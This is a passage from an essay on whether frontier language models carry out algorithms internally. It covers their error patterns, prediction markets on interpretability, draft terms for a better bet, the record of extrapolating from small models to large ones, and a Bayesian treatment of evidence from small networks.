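Several models clearly depend on written steps to be reliable at simple symbolic tasks, although providers count tokens differently and a model can also work through a problem in its visible answer. With those steps, the best models are almost perfectly consistent, as one would expect if they follow a procedure. They score much lower when they write little, which suggests that their forward passes alone often don't carry out the same procedure reliably.

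GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors, most of them on other kinds of question, aren't random. Its chance of answering a question correctly was 97.9% for at least one of four tries and 97.5% for all four. If it slipped at random with the same overall accuracy, these figures would be nearly 100% and about 91%. So it gets a few particular questions wrong almost every time. It usually answers close variants of those questions correctly, whereas a model with no procedure for a type of question should fail the whole family.

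Some errors fit the heuristic prediction about training frequency. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail. Other errors show that a model's written steps don't always determine its answer. The smallest models made nearly all of the 132 slips in simple text procedures, and in 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different one.

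The scores don't measure reliability on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Human volunteers also made mistakes. They answered the original question from each family correctly 90.8% of the time, and the researchers attributed every miss to human error. These mistakes don't show that people can't count or sort by a procedure.

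### Proofs of open problems

Models that make these elementary mistakes have also contributed to major mathematical results. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations and a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written, so such results refute the claim that language models only return stored answers.

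Correct proofs don't identify the mechanism that produced them, because a proof is correct however it was found. A system could use heuristics to propose thousands of steps, most of them useless, and keep the ones that pass a proof checker. The checker is an algorithm, but it runs in an external tool. A model with exact internal procedures for algebra and logic could produce the same proof.

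## Tests and bets that could settle the question

A model's correct answers rarely show how it produced them, so a useful bet on whether frontier models implement algorithms has to specify what someone would find inside a model. Three markets on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on yes-or-no questions, come close to this subject, but none could settle it. A market's price serves as the traders' joint estimate of the probability of "yes", and the question's writer usually decides the outcome.

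### Three markets

In Manifold's *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic be able to…*, a user called Vluzko asked whether such a model could generalise to large-number arithmetic by 2026. "Small" and "large" were relative, so a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits would count if it could handle 100 digits. Success at addition alone was enough. The question resembles the general claim that an algorithm keeps giving right answers outside the range of the training data.

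Vluzko resolved the market YES on 6 January 2026, after trying 100-digit arithmetic on Claude Opus and finding that it "had no issues". Models that write out their reasoning were eligible, so the result is weak evidence about what happens in a forward pass. The question was interesting only if the model's training data lacked 100-digit arithmetic, and nobody checked that for Claude. Vluzko thought that including much of it would waste money.

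The traders argued over a paper in which transformers with a special encoding of digit positions generalised to longer numbers. Vluzko rejected it because those networks did only narrow tasks and weren't language models. One trader remarked that people were just betting on which interpretation the creator would accept. The comments also include a good suggestion to test the question on a small language model trained from scratch, and a prediction that nobody would do it.

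Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, set a very different test in the Manifold market *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful…*, which resolves YES only if someone uncovers a pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky decides whether a finding qualifies. He rules out stored facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and methods already known in 2006, such as k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case using the most similar stored examples. When a trader asked for a behaviour whose explanation would count, he suggested "Being able to talk like a person."

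A known algorithm therefore wouldn't count. Finding the Clock in a frontier model would show that frontier models implement algorithms, but this market could still resolve NO because the trigonometry is centuries old. It could also resolve YES if researchers found a new kind of representation that isn't part of any algorithm. The price mainly reflects how likely traders think it is that we will soon learn something new about cognition from language models, and that Yudkowsky will agree that it's new. He sold his own shares to avoid a conflict of interest, which makes him a fairer judge but doesn't make his decision easier to predict.

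A copy of the Manifold page saved in May 2026 shows a price of 26%. A copy saved in December 2025 shows 11% but also more traders and more money bet, so 11% may be the later price.

Nevin Wetherill's Manifold market, *Will researchers extract a novel program from the weights of an LLM…*, would resolve yes if someone developed a technique by the end of 2025 for translating an algorithm in the weights of a language model with more than 50 billion parameters into a program in a language such as C or Python. A program that the model wrote on request didn't count, nor did one that just copied every weight into a variable. But the extracted program didn't have to work the same way as the algorithm inside the model, and nobody had to understand it.

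With those allowances, passing the test wouldn't show how the model works. The program could reach its answers by a different route from the model's, and a bag of heuristics translated into thousands of "if" statements might qualify. The test is also too strict in one way, since researchers could establish how a model adds without a general technique for extracting programs. A trader commenting on Manifold thought that Nanda's paper on the addition transformer would count, going by the market's title alone, but that network is about 250,000 times too small to meet the detailed terms.

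A copy of the market saved in February 2026 showed a price of 27%, with 11 traders. In June 2026, *Nevin Wetherill*, a page on Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed the market as closed at 23%, with 13 traders and no outcome. The price is almost no evidence either way, because so few people set it and the market's creator hasn't settled the question months after the deadline.

### Terms for a better bet

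A better bet would name one model and one task and be settled by measurements inside the model. Kimi K3 is a reasonable choice because it is very large and its weights are public. Some of the rules can come from another market, Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought…*, whose creator wanted to know whether a model could add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. That market excludes written reasoning and special training on such questions, and it requires a temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) of zero.

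| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Claim | Kimi K3 adds by a compact procedure that an entrant wrote down in advance. |
| Task | Add two whole numbers from 0 to 999, answering immediately at temperature zero, with no written steps or tools. |
| Procedure | A program of at most 30 lines, with no table of more than 100 entries, that names its intermediate quantities. Entrants publish it before anyone examines Kimi K3's weights or activations on this task. |
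| Finding the quantities | Entrants may use only a linear map, and the rules limit its dimensions beforehand. |
| Held-out inputs | The judge draws 20 of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits at random. No problem used for fitting may contain them. |
| Threshold | At least 90% interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps that give the answer the procedure predicts) on 2,000 held-out swaps. The predicted answer must be wrong for both original problems. |
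| Rival | A bag of heuristics fitted to the same problems scores at least 20 points lower. |
| Controls | Deleting the mapped directions at least halves the model's accuracy, while deleting as many random directions costs less than 5 points. The same kind of map fails on a copy with random weights. |
| Judge | An interpretability researcher who holds no shares, has entered no procedure, and runs all the final tests. |
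| Deadline | 31 December 2027. |

An entrant might propose, for example, that Kimi K3 computes the rough size of the sum and its last two digits separately, and then picks the number ending in those digits that is nearest the estimate. If the base problem is 367 + 215 = 582 and the source is 111 + 102 = 213, swapping in the source's last two digits should make the model answer 613, because 613 is 31 away from 582 and 513 is 69 away. A model that stored each digit separately would answer 513.

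The limits on the program's length and tables exclude lookup tables and long lists of rules. The rival is there to check that the swaps separate a compact procedure from a bag of heuristics. It could contain rules like those Nikankin and colleagues catalogued, with weights fitted to the model's normal answers. In each swap, the rules that the rival assigns to the swapped directions would take their input from the source problem, and the rest from the base problem. If this rival predicts the patched answers nearly as well as the entrant's program, the swaps haven't shown that the model uses the program.

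The bet also needs rules for results that are too close to call or can't be scored. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels the result of one registered analysis "unclear" because a gain of 6.4 points fell short of the required 8.25, and another "unscorable" because the measurement failed a sanity check. Here, a score near 90% on 2,000 swaps has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If the threshold falls inside that margin, the judge could run 10,000 new swaps, which would reduce the margin to about 0.6 points. If the result is still too close, or if Kimi K3 gets fewer than 95% of the ordinary sums right, everyone should get their stakes back.

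A NO would rule out only the procedures people had entered, and Kimi K3 might add by one nobody thought of. Allowing up to five entries would reduce this problem, but the judge would have to use fresh swaps for each and a stricter margin of error, because with five entries, one is more likely to pass by luck. A YES would establish the causal claim for one task. A second market on whether the same program and map predict the model's answers on four-digit numbers would begin to test the general claim.

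Before anyone examined the model's internals, traders would have little to go on except smaller models, so the market price at that point would also show how much they trust the extrapolation.

### Predicting the next size

A bet on a single model can't test whether mechanisms change gradually with size, the premise that the continuity argument depends on most. A stronger test would use one family of models and go as follows:

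1. Work out the mechanism for a task in the smallest members of the family, using several random seeds at each size.
2. Measure how its features vary with size, such as the number of frequencies it uses, the depth at which the sum first appears, and the damage from deleting it.
3. Publish numerical predictions for the next size, with a probability for each and a list of conditions that would make it unscorable.
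4. Examine the next size and score every prediction.
5. Add the new results to the account and repeat with the size after that.

The models need the same training data and design, because otherwise a prediction might fail for reasons unrelated to size. Pythia would be suitable, as would Delphi, a newer suite of open models. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that its developers registered a forecast of the final loss of their largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. They fitted the forecast to smaller models, using 300 times less computing power than the large model needed, and it was within 0.2% of the result. The suite's training budgets differ by a factor of about 33,000, so researchers could test a prediction over many steps in scale. However, the forecast concerned only loss, not mechanisms.

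Something close to the full test already exists for a rule of English. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models with 11.5 million parameters and tracked whether they continued "Sue cried because" with "she". One model trained on web text followed the rule on 94% of new prompts by step 925. By step 3,500 it followed the rule on almost none, because a general preference for "he" had overtaken the rule, although the data still contained examples of it. They also registered predictions about the same rule in public models, including five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They expected smaller models to lose the rule more completely.

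The models ranked in the predicted order, with a rank correlation of 0.894 between size and survival of the rule, and those with 410 million parameters or more kept it. Predictions of exact magnitudes were less successful. One missed its threshold by 0.008, and another, about the boundary between collapse and survival, also failed. The results are good evidence that a trend found in a tiny model can extend to models a hundred times larger. A trend is also more informative than a single small model, since someone who examined only the finished 70-million-parameter model would have concluded that Pythia models ignore the rule.

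Li and Sreedhar mostly predicted behaviour. Predictions about mechanisms need more care, because it is easy to set a test that can't fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a 104,000-parameter transformer that checks whether brackets match. Three turned out to be trivial for that one network, because one compared the network's weights with a specification built from those same weights, and the other two compared a measurement with a formula that equals it by definition. The fourth was a real test, and the network failed it, missing the limit by a factor of 1.74.

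The trivial tests became real ones when McCann applied them to separately trained copies of the network, and the predictions failed. Predicted and measured effects had correlations between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the required 0.99. McCann found that the copies computed the same function but used internal directions that differed by an essentially random rotation, and nine versions of Pythia-70M differed in the same way. A registered prediction should therefore concern properties that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as how many dimensions a quantity occupies and what happens when someone deletes them, rather than particular directions in the residual stream.

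Having several seeds at each size also matters because results pooled across sizes can mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), two measurements of circuits had a correlation of 0.96 when the researchers pooled models of different sizes, but an average of only 0.01 within individual models. The researchers also warn that five models are too few to separate the effects of size from those of other factors that change with it.

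The score should reward honest uncertainty. If a researcher gives prediction i the probability pᵢ, and oᵢ is 1 if it comes true and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score for n predictions is

(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

and lower is better. A prediction made with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Some researchers already publish what this calculation requires. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people merge models, lists fourteen predictions with the confidence its author or authors had in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

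Beating 0.25 isn't enough, however. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks whether explanations of mechanisms can improve on black-box baselines, which ignore a model's internals. In this test, the baseline could be a curve fitted to the smaller models' measurements without knowledge of the proposed mechanism. If the curve predicts the result for the next model size as well as the mechanism does, knowing the mechanism hasn't improved the prediction.

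Researchers can also ask whether two sizes share a procedure without first describing it. The method in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* alters parts of a model that don't matter for a task, which gives a variant that should still use the same procedure. It then checks whether the model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of another model. If both models use the same procedure, the variant should win only about half the time. With s wins in 2n comparisons, the score is

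1 − |s/n − 1|,

which is 1 when the variant wins half the comparisons and 0 when it wins all of them. On hand-built transformers that detect repeated numbers, the method distinguished those that sort from those that count. On the task of choosing the right name, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the Pythia and GPT-2 families and 0.13 between them. High scores within a family are encouraging, but its members also share their training data and design, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. A registered test should include a model from the same family that is known to use a different procedure.

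### The record so far

The clearest successes in predicting large models from small ones concern performance. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of that power. The programming predictions were accurate except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

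Performance can also change direction as models grow. In the Hindsight Neglect test, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, but the examples in its prompt make the actual outcome look like the right guide. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models started near chance and fell below it as they grew. GPT-4 did well, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have given the wrong prediction.

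The evidence on mechanisms is more mixed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a similar hub of features for reading and writing memories in models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, though it sits in deeper layers in the larger models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that models of about 1 billion parameters from different families reach the same ability through different mechanisms, and concludes that asking for "the" circuit makes no sense. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reports that language models arrange months and weekdays in loops. However, Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use its loop of months to add.

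| Extrapolation | Registered first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss | Yes | Held |
| Loss of the largest Delphi model | Yes | Held |
| GPT-4's success on programming problems | Yes | Held in part: too optimistic on the easiest group |
| Loss of the "she" rule in Pythia | Yes | Held in part: right order, some wrong magnitudes |
| Numbers on circles, from addition networks to language models | No | Held |
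| Induction heads, from two-layer models to larger ones | No | Held in part: present, but less important for few-shot learning |
| Steps for choosing a name, from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B | No | Held in part: similar steps, different heads |
| Memory hub, from 4 to 14 billion parameters | No | Held in part: moved to deeper layers |
| Circuits spread over more heads as models grow | No | Held in part: Venkatesh found that attention design mattered more |
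| Llama adds months by rotation | No | Failed |
| Larger models do worse on Hindsight Neglect | No | Failed: GPT-4 reversed the trend |
| One circuit per ability across model families | No | Failed |

The rows aren't a random sample, so they don't give a success rate. They suggest that loss extrapolates well within a single training recipe, and that the general form of a mechanism carries over more often than its location or importance. None of the four registered predictions was about which algorithm a model uses.

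### How much one small-model finding should count

Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, but it is far too faint to detect. Experimenters have instead looked for an equivalent effect in fluids that flow faster than sound, so that sound can't escape. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) shows that a result in a fluid should raise one's confidence in the claim about black holes if some uncertain assumption makes the effect more likely in both systems, but is otherwise evidence only about fluids.

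Their model can be adapted to transformers. Let X be the claim that training on addition pushes transformers of any size towards compact procedures. Let M be the claim that a certain frontier model adds by such a procedure, and let E be a successful analysis of a small network. If E bears on M only through X, then

P(M | E) = P(M | X) · P(X | E) + P(M | not X) · P(not X | E).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that X has a probability of 50% at first. The small network learns a compact procedure with probability 70% if X is true and 30% if it is false. The analysis reports such a procedure 90% of the time when the network has one and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The probability of E, a report of such a procedure, is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 if X is true, and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 if it is false. Seeing E therefore raises the probability of X from 50% to 66%.

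How much this changes the probability of M depends on how strong the link is between small and large models. Suppose that with a strong link, M has a probability of 80% if X is true and 20% if X is false, and that with a weak link, the figures are 55% and 45%. After one finding, X has a probability of 66%, so the probability of M is 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.34, or about 60%, with the strong link and about 52% with the weak one.

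| Probability of M (invented numbers) | At first | One finding | Three findings | Unlimited findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link | 50% | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Weak link | 50% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The last column shows what Dardashti and colleagues call saturation. Once findings in small networks have made X almost certain, further findings add almost no support for M, because X doesn't guarantee M. The columns for several findings also assume that each comes from a different kind of network, and four more copies of the modular addition transformer would be much weaker evidence.

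The favourable conditions of the small experiments make their findings even weaker evidence. A network with a single task, evenly spread data and heavy weight decay might learn a compact procedure whether or not X is true. If the probability of that result is 95% when X is true and 85% when X is false, instead of 70% and 30%, one finding raises M from 50% to only 51%, even with the strong link. A small model trained on messy, varied data would be a better test because it could more easily fail to learn a compact procedure.

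*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects to using fluids to learn about black holes because nobody can examine a black hole closely enough to confirm that the two are alike in the relevant respects. The final step therefore remains an argument from analogy. The same objection applies to language models whose weights are private, but researchers can inspect Kimi K3's weights directly. If an analysis of the frontier model had the same hypothetical reliability as the analysis of the small network, one positive result would raise M from 50% to 90%, and one negative result would lower it to 10%.
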